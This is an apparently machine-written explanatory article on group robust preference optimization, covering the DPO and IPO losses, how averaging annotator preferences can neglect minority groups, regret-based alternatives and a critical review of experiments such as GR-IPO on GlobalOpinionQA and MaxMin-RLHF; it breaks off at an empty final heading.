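# Group robust preference optimization and the protection of minority annotator groups

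## How training on human preferences can neglect minority groups

Group robust preference optimization is a method for training language models on human judgements when different groups of judges have different preferences. Standard training minimizes the average error over all judgements, which Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) argue favours the majority. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, they proposed minimizing the error on the group whose judgements the model fits worst. They abbreviate the method to GRPO, but it is unrelated to DeepSeek's group relative policy optimization, a reinforcement learning method with the same abbreviation in which a "group" is a set of answers sampled for the same prompt.

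An annotator group here is a set of people who supply judgements and share a label, such as a country, an ethnicity or a team within a company. A minority group is one that supplies a small share of the data. It is not necessarily the group that the model fits worst, and the case for group robust preference optimization depends partly on how often it is.

### From judgements to a trained model

The raw material is the preference pair: a prompt with two answers, one of which an annotator has marked as preferred. To turn such pairs into a training signal, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It gives every answer a hidden score, the reward r, and makes the chance that an annotator picks answer A over answer B depend only on the difference between the two rewards:

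P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of about 1.05 gives 74%, and a difference of about 2.2 gives 90%. The model assigns each answer a single reward, so it cannot represent two groups that rank the same answers in opposite orders.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses preference pairs in two stages. Developers first fit a reward model to the pairs. They then train the language model to score well on it, with a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, normally the language model as it was before this stage. A parameter, β, sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results so that the probabilities sum to one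 (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026, *Which Preferences to Train On?*). A small β therefore turns modest differences in reward into very large differences in probability.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same solution without a separate reward model. Since the solution ties rewards to probabilities, the formula also runs backwards, and the language model's own probabilities can stand in for the reward. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, the DPO loss is

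loss = −log σ(β·h), with h = log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − log[π(l)/π₀(l)]

where π is the probability under the model in training and π₀ the probability under the reference model. The quantity h measures how far training has shifted the odds towards the preferred answer. Developers minimize the average of this loss over all pairs, so a group that supplied four fifths of the pairs carries four fifths of the weight. As for β, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, describe 0.1 as a common default.

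### The argument

Ramesh and colleagues do not number their steps, but their case comes down to four premises:

1. Annotators fall into groups with different preferences.
2. Training on the average loss favours some of these groups over others.
3. Serving a group much worse than the rest is unacceptable.
4. Minimizing the worst-group loss, meaning the average loss of the group for which that loss is highest, repairs this at a tolerable cost.

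Therefore developers should minimize the worst-group loss.

Premises 1 and 2 are factual claims that can be checked with arithmetic and data. Premise 3 is a value judgement. Premise 4 combines a factual claim with a value judgement, and Ramesh and colleagues concede that their objective "might be overly conservative" and might lower average performance.

### What averaging does to a 20% minority

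Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and the model has no information about who is asking. If 80% of annotators prefer A nine times in ten and the other 20% prefer B nine times in ten, the pooled preference for A is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 74% preference corresponds to a reward difference of log(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability, the trained model's odds in favour of A are (0.74/0.26) raised to the power 1/β. At β = 1, the odds are 2.85 to 1, so the model gives answer A 74% of the time, matching its share of the votes. At β = 0.1, the odds are about 35,000 to 1.

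The minority therefore loses influence twice, because averaging leaves B with only 26% of the pooled preference and optimization then nearly eliminates that share, including the majority's own occasional preference for B. The second step doesn't show up in the training loss, because developers compute it on σ(β·h), which settles at 74% whichever β they choose, while users receive answers drawn from π. A larger minority hardly helps. If it makes up 40% of annotators, the pooled preference for A falls to 58%, but β = 0.1 still turns that into odds of about 25 to 1 in favor of A. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which training disregards minority preferences.

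These figures describe the exact optimum with unlimited data, and real training runs usually stop well short of it. They also assume that the prompt doesn't identify the user's group. Ramesh and colleagues add a group label to the prompt, either as text or as an index. With the label, the two groups no longer have to share one set of probabilities, so if a group still fares badly, there must be another cause. A flexible enough model with enough data could learn a separate answer for each group, even under the average loss.

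### Three causes of poor service

Ramesh and colleagues mention imbalanced data and the difficulty of learning some groups' preferences, and they allow for groups that favour different answers to the same prompt. It helps to distinguish these problems because they call for different remedies.

The simplest cause of neglect is a lack of data from a group. A small group contributes little to each training step, and its few preference pairs give a noisy picture of what its members want. The imbalance between groups can be large even when researchers recruit by quota. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reports that in a subset of HUMAINE, a dataset recruited this way, one ethnic group supplied 14,266 votes and another 1,392. Collecting more data from the small group, or giving more weight to the data it has, should help.

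Some groups' preferences are harder to learn, whatever the size of the group. The preferences may depend on subtle features of an answer, or the members may disagree with each other. If a group splits evenly on every pair, even the best model will have a loss of log 2 (about 0.69) on that group, the same as guessing, no matter how much data the group supplies. A high loss is therefore weak evidence that a group is being neglected.

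Groups can also prefer conflicting answers to the same prompt, as in the 80/20 example without labels. No single mix of answers then suits both groups, even if each has plenty of data and clear preferences.

Lee and colleagues prove a lemma that shows when maximizing the average score harms a minority whose preferences conflict with the majority's. They study models that users steer by setting weights on goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness, but the same arithmetic applies to groups. Suppose a region of preferences makes up a share ε of the whole, and one model scores Δ higher than another outside that region and Δ lower inside it. The first model's average score is then higher by (1 − 2ε)Δ, which is positive whenever ε is below one half, but its score for the worst-served preference is lower by Δ. Training on the average therefore favors the first model, while training on the worst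 case favors the second.

This result depends heavily on the gain and loss being equal in size. If each minority member loses k times as much as each majority member gains, the average favours the sacrifice only when the minority's share, ε, is below 1/(1 + k). For a 20% minority, the threshold is k = 4, so an average objective protects the group only from per-person losses more than four times as large as the majority's per-person gains.

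### Do annotator groups want different things?

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, built the HUMAINE dataset by asking 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to talk to two anonymous models side by side and choose the better one. They compared 28 models and recruited across 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics. A model's rank within a group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Age made the largest difference, although much of the worry about minorities concerns ethnicity. One model, Mistral's Magistral Medium, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55; in Britain it went from second to tenth. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so some of these differences in rank may reflect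 near-ties more than strong disagreement.

Ali and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five answers to gender-related prompts on toxicity, helpfulness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and emotional awareness. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did. But only seven of the twenty possible effects of gender, age, politics and ethnicity on the five scales were statistically significant. Agreement within groups was also low. On toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) was between 0.33 and 0.44 for every group they used in training.

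In other studies, the effect of annotators' demographics depends on what they are rating. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) links polarized labels for toxicity and hate speech to annotators' ethnicity in all but one of the datasets it examines. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) finds almost no difference between the recorded demographic groups in how inclined raters were to choose actions that show a given psychological trait, based on about 23,000 annotations, mostly from the United States and Britain. Ethnicity may matter more in rating hate speech because some hate speech targets ethnic groups.

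The best evidence on preferences across countries comes from a survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose between answers that the researchers had selected to express opposing values, such as religious tradition and secular reason. In all five countries, preferences clustered around the balanced answer but spread widely in every direction. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) cites older survey research by Fischer and Schwartz, which similarly found that values vary much more within countries than between them.

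Premise 1 therefore holds in a modest form. Groups differ on average on some questions and for some ways of grouping people, but most disagreement is within groups. Even a model that matched the typical member of every country would disappoint many people in each one.

### Does preference training widen the gaps?

The most direct support for premise 2 comes from Imai and colleagues, who used DPO to train a one-billion-parameter Llama model on PRISM and the English part of Community Alignment, two datasets that record who the annotators are. PRISM has about 1,500 annotators. Community Alignment, collected by Zhang and colleagues, has 3,603 in five countries across all its languages. For each education level, Imai and colleagues measured how much more probable the trained model made the answers annotators preferred than the ones they rejected. On both datasets, groups with fewer comparisons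 tended to score below average.

The argument predicts this pattern, but the test set held only 425 examples per dataset, so the results for the smallest groups are based on very few examples. Because the gap was measured after training, it is also unclear whether DPO created it or it already existed. Nor can PRISM be used to determine which of the three causes is responsible, since each of its prompts has a single annotator and two groups never judge the same one. Community Alignment is better suited to this, because it has 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged.

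Differences in group size can by themselves produce an apparent gap between groups. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compares models' ratings with those of different demographic groups, then repeats the comparison using one randomly chosen annotation per group for each item. In base models, which have had no instruction training, the gaps shrank substantially and a few changed sign. The gaps also shrank in instruction-tuned models, but the gap by race kept its direction in every model. The number of annotations per group therefore explains some of the difference between groups, though some of it does seem to come from the instruction-tuned models themselves.

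Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, drew a panel of 145 PRISM annotators by lottery, under quotas that matched the US adult population on seven attributes, including ethnicity, religion and age. They trained Llama models of one to eight billion parameters on the panel's judgements alone, weighting each member equally. They then compared these with models trained on the full pool, using as the standard 75 principles that a separate representative panel of Americans had produced. The panel-trained models ranked first under all six methods of combining the rankings, even though they had learned from far fewer people, and their advantage grew with model size. This shows that training on a skewed pool can produce worse models, but because the principles came from a national panel, it does not show that any particular minority was better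 served.

Ali and colleagues trained separate models on equal amounts of feedback from opposing groups. Models trained on feedback from liberals scored 5.0 percentage points better on emotional awareness than models trained on feedback from conservatives, and models trained on feedback from White people scored 4.7 points better than those trained on feedback from Black people. On toxicity, models trained on women's feedback scored 3.4 points better than those trained on men's. The choice of group therefore affected the models' scores, but only by a few points.

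The evidence that chat models come to favour some populations is older and fairly strong, but much of it suggests causes other than preference training. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) tested nine open models at successive stages of development. One task was to guess the secret word in transcripts of a word game between speakers of American, Indian or Nigerian English. Before fine-tuning and preference training, the models did about equally badly on all three dialects. Afterwards, the gap between dialects grew from about 1% to as much as 17.1%. Most of that growth came from supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. In one Mistral model, it raised accuracy by 29.3 points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian and 15.2 for Indian. Preference training had a much smaller effect.

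Ryan and colleagues also compared the models' opinions with national surveys. In the base version of Llama 2, agreement with Americans was 0.3 points higher than with Jordanians and 2.5 points lower than with Nigerians. In the chat version, it was 4.5 points higher than with Jordanians and 3.5 points higher than with Nigerians. The researchers found no significant change in the gap between the United States and Germany or Australia. Meta had not released the intermediate Llama model, so this comparison cannot separate the effects of the two training stages. The study's other three chat models were trained on preferences from GPT-4, so they are poor evidence about majorities and minorities among human annotators.

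Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed the training stages more closely, using 550 value-laden questions from PRISM. Supervised fine-tuning on one dataset raised a Llama model's probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38. DPO on a popular preference dataset moved no stance on abortion, immigration or climate change by more than 0.13. They attribute this to the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets expressing nearly the same values, so that the pairs carry little information about values. When they built artificial pairs that expressed clearly different values, preference training did change the model's stances.

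Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. When they sampled four answers to an everyday prompt from a typical model, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. They then trained two Llama models towards particular values on PRISM's prompts and original candidate answers, with an automated judge picking the answer that better fitted the target value. Models trained with DPO and the other fine-tuning methods beat the original model at a rate close to chance. When the candidates instead came from a model told to write four answers representing diverse values, the win rate rose to roughly 70% to 90%. If the candidates do not include the kind of answer a group prefers, the group cannot express that preference in the data, and giving its pairs more weight in training will not supply the missing answer.

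## Training on the worst-served group: the objective and the algorithm

Ramesh and colleagues replace the average in DPO with a maximum. Sort the preference pairs by group, and let L_g be the average DPO loss on the pairs from group g. The group robust version of DPO, GR-DPO, looks for the model π that solves

minimize over π: max over g of L_g(π)

A group's size does not appear in this expression, so if a group with 200 pairs has the highest average loss, it alone determines the outcome, even when another group has 20,000 pairs.

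Finding the maximum exactly would mean computing every group's loss on all its data at every training step. An equivalent form avoids this. Give each group a weight α_g, with weights that are never negative and add up to one, and solve

minimize over π: max over α of Σ α_g·L_g(π)

A weighted average of the group losses cannot exceed the largest loss, and it equals that loss when the worst group has all the weight, so the two expressions always have the same value. The weighted form describes a zero-sum game in which one player chooses the model to minimize the weighted loss and the other chooses the group weights to maximize it.

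The idea comes from group distributionally robust optimization, a family of methods for models that may be used on a different mix of groups than they were trained on. *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) applied it to topics in text. A language model trained only on Yelp reviews had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 32 on such reviews, but one trained on 10% reviews and 90% news had a perplexity of 43. Training on the worst mixture of topics lowered the second figure by 5.5 points. That paper limited how far the mixture could stray from the training data, but *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) allowed any mixture, so the worst one always consists of a single group. The models in the later paper are not given an example's group as input, whereas Ramesh and colleagues put the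 group label in the prompt.

### One step of the algorithm

Let N be the total number of pairs and N_g the number from group g. Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a pair at random from the whole dataset, so that group g comes up with probability N_g/N.
2. Compute the pair's loss under the current model, ℓ = −log σ(β·h), and multiply its group's weight by exp(η·ℓ·N/N_g), where η is a step size.
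3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Move the model's parameters down the gradient of ℓ, scaled by α_g·N/N_g and a second step size.

The published algorithm listing gives the loss as log σ(β·h), without the minus sign. Following it literally would shift weight towards the best-served groups and train the model to favour rejected answers. This is evidently a slip, since the sign is correct in Ramesh and colleagues' objective and conference slides.

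For example, a dataset might have 800 majority pairs and 200 minority pairs, with both group weights starting at 0.5 and η = 0.1. If the first draw is a minority pair with a loss of 1.24, the exponent is 0.1 × 1.24 × (1000/200) = 0.62, and the minority's weight rises to 0.93, or 0.65 after renormalization. If the first draw is instead a majority pair with a loss of 0.41, the exponent is 0.1 × 0.41 × (1000/800) = 0.05, and the majority's weight rises to only 0.51 after renormalization.

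Whichever group is sampled gains weight, because the loss is never negative, so the balance between groups depends on their average growth over many steps. The factor N/N_g compensates for how rarely a small group is sampled. On average, the logarithm of a group's weight before renormalization therefore grows by η·L_g per step, which is 0.124 for the minority and 0.041 for the majority. If the losses stayed at these values, the minority would typically hold 90% of the weight after about 26 steps.

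The weights then determine how strongly each pair changes the model. With a weight of 0.65, a minority pair counts 0.65 × 5 = 3.25 times as much as it would under the average loss. Importance weighting, the simpler remedy, fixes both weights at 0.5. A minority pair then counts 2.5 times as much and a majority pair 0.625 times, a ratio of four to one that exactly offsets the difference in group size. GR-DPO gives the minority more weight than this when the minority's loss stays higher, but it shifts weight to the majority if the model fits the majority worse.

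Because the multiplications accumulate, the weights reflect all past losses, and a group that did badly early on can keep a large weight after another has fallen behind. In *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*, Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that the data source with the highest smoothed loss changed an average of 31 times per 1,000 steps in their DPO experiments, with a range of 13 to 53. Their algorithm gradually discounts old losses and trains on the source whose recent loss, plus an allowance for uncertainty, is highest.

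### GR-IPO and the trade-off parameter

DPO has a weakness that has nothing to do with groups. Datasets often record a given comparison only once, so the preferred answer appears to win every time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a certain win requires an infinite difference in reward. The DPO loss therefore keeps falling as h grows, and training can push the rejected answer's probability towards zero whatever the value of β. Identity preference optimization (IPO) gives h a finite target instead:

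loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

In the 80/20 example from the previous section, with no group label and β = 0.1, IPO's target is 5. Since 74% of the votes pull h towards 5 and 26% towards −5, h settles at the weighted average, 2.4. This corresponds to odds of about 11 to 1 in favour of A, compared with 35,000 to 1 under DPO. Switching to IPO therefore removes much of the amplification that harms the minority, even before any reweighting of groups.

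GR-IPO minimizes the highest group average of this squared loss. The calculation is especially simple for a log-linear model, whose trainable parameters only weight fixed features of the prompt and answer, as when developers retrain just the last layer. For given group weights, the best parameters then solve a least-squares regression that weights each pair by α_g/N_g, and a formula gives them without gradient steps. The losses are on a very different scale from DPO's. At β = 0.01, which Ramesh and colleagues used for their language model, every pair starts with a loss of 50² = 2,500, which helps explain why their step size for the group weights was only 5 × 10⁻⁷.

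For developers who are unwilling to give up much average performance, they also propose a compromise:

(1 − χ)·Σ μ_g·L_g + χ·max over g of L_g

The developer fixes the weights μ_g in advance and sets χ between 0 and 1. A group's effective weight is (1 − χ)·μ_g + χ·α_g. With two groups, equal μ and χ = 0.5, neither group's weight can fall below 0.25 or rise above 0.75. With equal μ, χ = 0 gives importance weighting, while χ = 1 gives the full worst-group objective. In the paper's synthetic tests, a higher χ lowered the worst group's loss and raised the average loss, but the paper leaves the choice of χ to future work.

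### How fast it converges

Ramesh and colleagues prove that, after T steps, the expected worst-group loss exceeds the lowest attainable value by at most a constant times 1/√T. Halving the guaranteed error therefore takes four times as many steps. The proof requires the loss to be convex, bounded and limited in slope over a bounded convex set of parameters. The DPO loss meets these conditions if the model is log-linear and the reference model gives every answer the same probability. The result applies to the average of the parameters over all steps, which developers do not normally deploy. Ramesh and colleagues tuned all the layers in their language-model experiments, so the theorem does not cover those runs.

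The bound loosens in proportion to √(N/N_min) as the smallest group shrinks, where N is the total number of pairs and N_min is the number from that group. When that group's share of the pairs falls from 20% to 1%, N/N_min rises from 5 to 100, and the same guarantee takes twenty times as many steps. This happens because the sampling scheme rarely draws pairs from a tiny group and gives them a large multiplier when it does, which makes the updates noisy.

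An alternative is to pick a group uniformly at random and then a pair from it. Ramesh and colleagues show that this replaces N/N_min in the bound with the number of groups, which is never larger. They still chose proportional sampling for the main algorithm because it was the most numerically stable. Both bounds cover only the training pairs, so they do not guarantee that what the model learns from a small group will carry over to new prompts.

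### What group labels change

The losses in the 80/20 example show how much depends on the label:

| Training | Majority loss | Minority loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, no labels | 0.41 | 1.24 | 0.57 |
| Worst-group loss, no labels | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Either objective, with labels | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Without labels, any change that helps one group hurts the other. Worst-group training makes their losses equal, at a modelled preference for A of 50%. This raises the majority's loss by 0.28 and lowers the minority's by 0.55. Importance weighting would give the same result here, because the two groups' preferences are mirror images.

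Naming the annotator's group in the prompt removes the conflict, because the model can learn a 90% preference for A for the majority and a 90% preference for B for the minority. Each group's loss is then 0.33, the lowest possible when annotators depart from their group's usual choice one time in ten.

With any number of groups, a flexible enough model with enough data can minimize every group loss L_g at once. A model that does so also minimizes every weighted average of the losses and their maximum. The average and worst-group objectives then share a solution, and the group weights affect only how training reaches it.

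Ramesh and colleagues prove a closely related result in an appendix, about applying the worst-group rule to the stage of RLHF that trains the model to score well on the reward. Their lemma shows that the rule does not change the best model. They rewrite each group's result as a distance between the trained model and the ordinary RLHF solution, plus a term that training cannot change. The ordinary solution reduces all the distances to zero at once, so no choice of group weights can favour a different model. They conclude that robustness at this stage brings no benefit, and they apply the rule to the preference loss instead. But an unrestricted model can also minimize every group's preference loss at once, so the same reasoning applies there.

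Emphasizing the worst group can therefore matter only when limited capacity, data or training time keeps the model from fitting every group. Sagawa and colleagues showed this with image classifiers. One of their datasets has 4,795 photographs of birds, most against the expected background, and only 56 show a waterbird on land. Networks trained to convergence fitted nearly every training image under either objective, and worst-group training did no better than average training on new images from the worst group. When the researchers stopped training early, accuracy on that group was 86.0% with worst-group training and 6.7% with average training. On a language task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the figures were 77.7% and 66.0%. Worst-group training lowered average accuracy by one to three points.

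A large language model can probably memorize a few thousand preference pairs. If it does, giving more weight to a small group's pairs will do little for that group on new prompts. So scarce data alone is a weak reason to expect GR-DPO to help, unless developers stop training early or otherwise limit how closely the model fits the pairs.

The prompt must also include the group label when people use the model. GR-DPO produces what Ramesh and colleagues call a "group conditioned language policy", which answers for whichever group the prompt names. The training objective doesn't directly constrain answers to prompts that name no group.

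### Loss or regret

Suppose a labelled dataset contains one group that splits 50/50 on every pair and another that splits 90/10, and the model has already learned both splits perfectly. The evenly split group still has the higher loss, 0.69 against 0.33. If the groups start with equal weights and η = 0.1, that group would typically hold 99% of the weight after about 125 steps, although further training could not lower its loss.

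The worst-group loss stays at 0.69 whether the 90/10 group's loss is 0.33 or 0.69, so a model that only guesses at that group's preferences also minimizes the objective. If the model is still learning those preferences when the weight shifts away from the group, it will learn the rest very slowly.

The usual solution is to measure regret, the gap between a group's loss and the lowest loss attainable for that group. A group whose annotators are evenly divided then has zero regret as soon as the model predicts an even split, so the training weight can shift to other groups. With group labels and a flexible enough model, the highest regret reaches zero only when every group has its lowest attainable loss.

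Minimizing the highest regret also gives a different answer from minimizing the worst-group loss when there are no group labels and the groups must share one set of probabilities. Suppose the 90/10 group leans towards A. Minimizing the worst-group loss makes the model predict a 50% preference for A, which is ideal for the evenly divided group but leaves the 90/10 group's loss 0.37 above its minimum. Minimizing the highest regret raises the prediction to 72% and leaves each group's loss about 0.10 above its minimum.

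Oren and colleagues had already encountered this problem with topics. Under the ordinary loss, their model concentrated almost entirely on difficult text such as long news stories, even where it had no room to improve. They corrected for this by subtracting an estimate of each topic's unavoidable loss, using a simple model that predicts each word from the one before. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) generalizes this approach by minimizing the largest regret across subgroups. GR-DPO builds on the work of Oren and colleagues but uses the uncorrected loss.

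For preference data, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization With Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use an example to argue for an objective based on regret. One user values three answers at 0, 0.01 and 0.02, and another values them at 0, 10 and 1. Maximizing the lowest reward selects the third answer, which gives the nearly indifferent user 0.01 more than the second answer would and the other user 9 less. Minimizing the largest regret selects the second answer.

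They also object that preference data do not determine the level of anyone's rewards, since adding the same amount to every answer's reward leaves all choices unchanged. GR-DPO avoids this problem because its loss depends only on differences between rewards, but it can still favour a group that has almost nothing to gain.

Their method infers groups from the annotators' choices, trains a model for each group and then looks for the mixture of these models with the smallest maximum regret. In a version of the paper published in 2026, Chidambaram and colleagues tested it on choices simulated from polls in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. The highest regret, measured in reward, was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO. (Zang and colleagues use "regret" in another sense, for how far the worst-group loss during training exceeds the lowest worst-group loss any model could achieve. They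 do not subtract each group's own best, so a divided group could dominate their measure too.)

Regret is the better measure of neglect, but it is harder to obtain. Developers must estimate the best attainable loss for each group, which usually means training an extra model per group, and the estimates are least reliable for the smallest groups. A model trained on 200 pairs might memorize them, making the group's attainable loss look close to zero and its regret too high. Or it might fail to learn preferences that depend on subtle features of an answer. The group would then appear as well served as it could be, and regret-based training would reduce its weight while it still needed help.

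## What the experiments measured

Ramesh and colleagues tested their method on simulated groups and on opinion surveys from five countries.

### Simulated groups

The simulation represents the prompt as a point in a square and the possible answers as eight numbered actions. Two groups score the actions by different formulas, but the model has one set of parameters for both, which limits how well it can fit each group. Every dataset contains 300 preference pairs, and Ramesh and colleagues repeated each test with 20 random seeds.

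The experiments cover three scenarios. In the first, the groups supply 20% and 80% of the pairs but are equally easy to learn. In the second, the groups are the same size, but one is harder to learn because each of its pairs matches an action with its nearest neighbour, while the other group's pairs match an action with the most distant one. The third combines both differences. The baselines are ordinary DPO and IPO and their importance-weighted versions.

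The experiments measured the worst group's loss on preference pairs held back from training. They also measured the worst group's reward error, which is the gap between the reward of the best action for that group and the reward of the action the model ranks first. Reward error is closer to what a user would notice, since the loss can fall without changing the model's top choice.

When the groups differ only in size, GR-DPO and GR-IPO do slightly better than importance weighting, though GR-IPO only matches it in one variant. The advantage is larger when one group is harder to learn. Importance weighting corrects only for size, so with groups of equal size it is the same as ordinary training. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers no significant advantage when groups are similar in both size and difficulty.

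In one variant, the features carry no information about the group, so the model has to treat both groups alike. When one group was also harder to learn, GR-IPO had a lower worst-group loss than IPO but a higher worst-group reward error, whether or not the groups were equal in size. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. A possible reason is that IPO sets the same target for every pair, even when the two actions earn almost the same reward, so extra weight on the harder group makes the model exaggerate small differences. GR-DPO had the lowest reward error of all the methods in the same tests.

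When the groups differed in both size and difficulty, a higher χ helped the worst group but worsened the average, as described earlier.

In every simulated pair, the action with the higher reward is the preferred one. No group is internally divided, so the simulation does not test what happens when a divided group receives weight that cannot help it.

### Opinion surveys from five countries

The only test on a language model used GR-IPO and Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google. The data came from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of 2,554 survey questions that records what percentage of people in each country chose each option. Ramesh and colleagues used 572 questions for Nigeria, 570 for Egypt, 376 for India, 309 for China and 712 for Japan.

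Each prompt names the country, states the question and lists the options, and the model answers with a single letter. The preferred answer is the country's most popular option, and the rejected answer is a random other option. The researchers gave the model one pass of supervised fine-tuning on the popular answers, then trained it with either IPO or GR-IPO, using five seeds for each.

GR-IPO lowered the loss and raised the accuracy for the worst-served country, and it narrowed the differences in loss between countries. The paper shows these results in charts without exact figures. The axis for the worst-served country's accuracy is marked at 70% and 75%, which suggests a gain of a few percentage points, and the axis for its loss is marked from 1,600 to 2,000.

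Those losses are high. Every pair starts at a loss of 2,500, and a loss of 1,800 corresponds to h ≈ 7.6, while IPO's target at this β is 50. But an h of 7.6 already multiplies the odds of the preferred letter by about 2,000. Differences in loss at this level mostly reflect how confident the model has become, so accuracy is the more informative measure.

Groups 2 and 5 were served worst. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, these are Egypt and Japan. Japan would then be among the worst served even though it supplied 28% of the questions, more than any other country, and therefore had the most influence under the average loss. Both groups had already scored poorly before preference training began, which Ramesh and colleagues attribute to the base model.

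Under the same numbering, China, the smallest group, was one of the three whose weight GR-IPO reduced. Importance weighting would have raised China's share of the influence from 12% to 20% and cut Japan's from 28% to 20%. GR-IPO therefore did something that a correction for group size could not do, but it did not protect the smallest group. The result supports the claim that some groups fare worse than others under ordinary training, but not the explanation that they fare worse because they are outnumbered.

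The evidence for the improvement is weak because the test sets are small. The researchers kept 10% of the questions for testing, or about 31 for China and 71 for Japan. At 70% accuracy, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 31 questions and 5 with 71. The comparison is somewhat more precise than this because both methods were tested on the same questions. Using five seeds reduces the sampling error only if each seed has a different test set.

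The tuning also favours GR-IPO. The researchers lowered IPO's learning rate when the average group loss stopped improving and GR-IPO's when the worst-group loss did. They then compared the two methods on worst-group loss, which only GR-IPO's schedule targeted. GR-IPO's best initial learning rate was also twice IPO's. An IPO run tuned for the worst group would have separated the effect of the objective from that of the tuning. The researchers did not test an importance-weighted baseline here, although they had included one in the simulations.

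Choosing a letter mostly tests whether the model knows which option is most popular in a named country, and shows little about how it would write an answer for someone who lives there. The stated aim was to match each country's full distribution of opinion, but the training pairs keep only the most popular option. This leaves out minorities within a country, so the data, like the simulations, contain no disagreement within a group.

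### One model for every group

GR-IPO could give each country its own answer because the prompt named the country. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) studied the harder problem of training one model to serve every group when the prompt does not identify the user's group.

They begin with a lower bound on how badly a model trained on a single reward must serve a given group. The shortfall is the difference between what the group's own ideal model would achieve and what the shared model achieves, both measured by that group's reward with the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model. It is at least

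c·ε(1 − η)/β²

where η is the group's share of the population, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and c depends on the model and its features. With two groups, ε is the distance between their preferences. In the earlier 80/20 example, one group picks answer A 90% of the time and the other 10%, so ε = 0.8. The product ε(1 − η) is then 0.64 for the minority and 0.16 for the majority, which makes the minority's guaranteed shortfall four times as large.

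The bound concerns disagreement between groups and applies even with unlimited data. Shrinking the minority from a 20% share to a 1% share raises it by only about 24%. Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result for single-reward training, but part of the problem also affects their own method, because if two groups have different ideal models, any single model must fall short for at least one of them.

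MaxMin-RLHF is a method for dividing that shortfall among the groups. It fits a separate reward model to each group. If the groups are unlabelled, it assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refits the models and repeats. At each step of reinforcement learning, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and trains the language model to raise that group's reward. This requires comparing reward levels across groups, which preference data do not determine. GR-DPO avoids this problem by using differences in reward.

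One experiment used GPT-2 to write film reviews. A simulated majority of 80% cared only that the reviews were positive, and a minority of 20% cared only that they were short. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. Single-reward training can therefore fail to satisfy a minority even when doing so would barely affect the majority. Because the two groups' preferences were compatible, the experiment does not show how well MaxMin-RLHF handles preferences that conflict.

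A larger experiment used GPT-4 to simulate annotators with different preferences. As the majority grew, a single reward model became worse at predicting the minority's choices:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 2:1 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| 6:1 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| 10:1 | 0.72 | 0.42 |

Most of the damage occurs by a majority-to-minority ratio of 2:1, when the minority still makes up a third of the annotators. From that ratio on, the reward model ranks more than half of the minority's pairs wrongly. This fits the argument that averaging favours the majority when the groups conflict and the model cannot tell them apart.

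Chakraborty and colleagues then trained Tulu2-7B, an open language model, and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the untrained version on 50 prompts. For the three minority groups, MaxMin-RLHF won 60%, 56% and 56% of comparisons, while single-reward models trained on 10:1 data won 45%, 46% and 45%. The majority groups also did slightly better under MaxMin-RLHF.

Much of this advantage may come from the data, because the researchers fitted the MaxMin reward models to users split evenly between the two groups. The fairer comparison is with the single-reward model trained on 1:1 data, which MaxMin-RLHF beat by 8, 2 and 3 percentage points for the groups that had been minorities, and by 1 to 2 points for the others. With 50 prompts, the standard error of each win rate is about 7 points.

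### When the minority is very small

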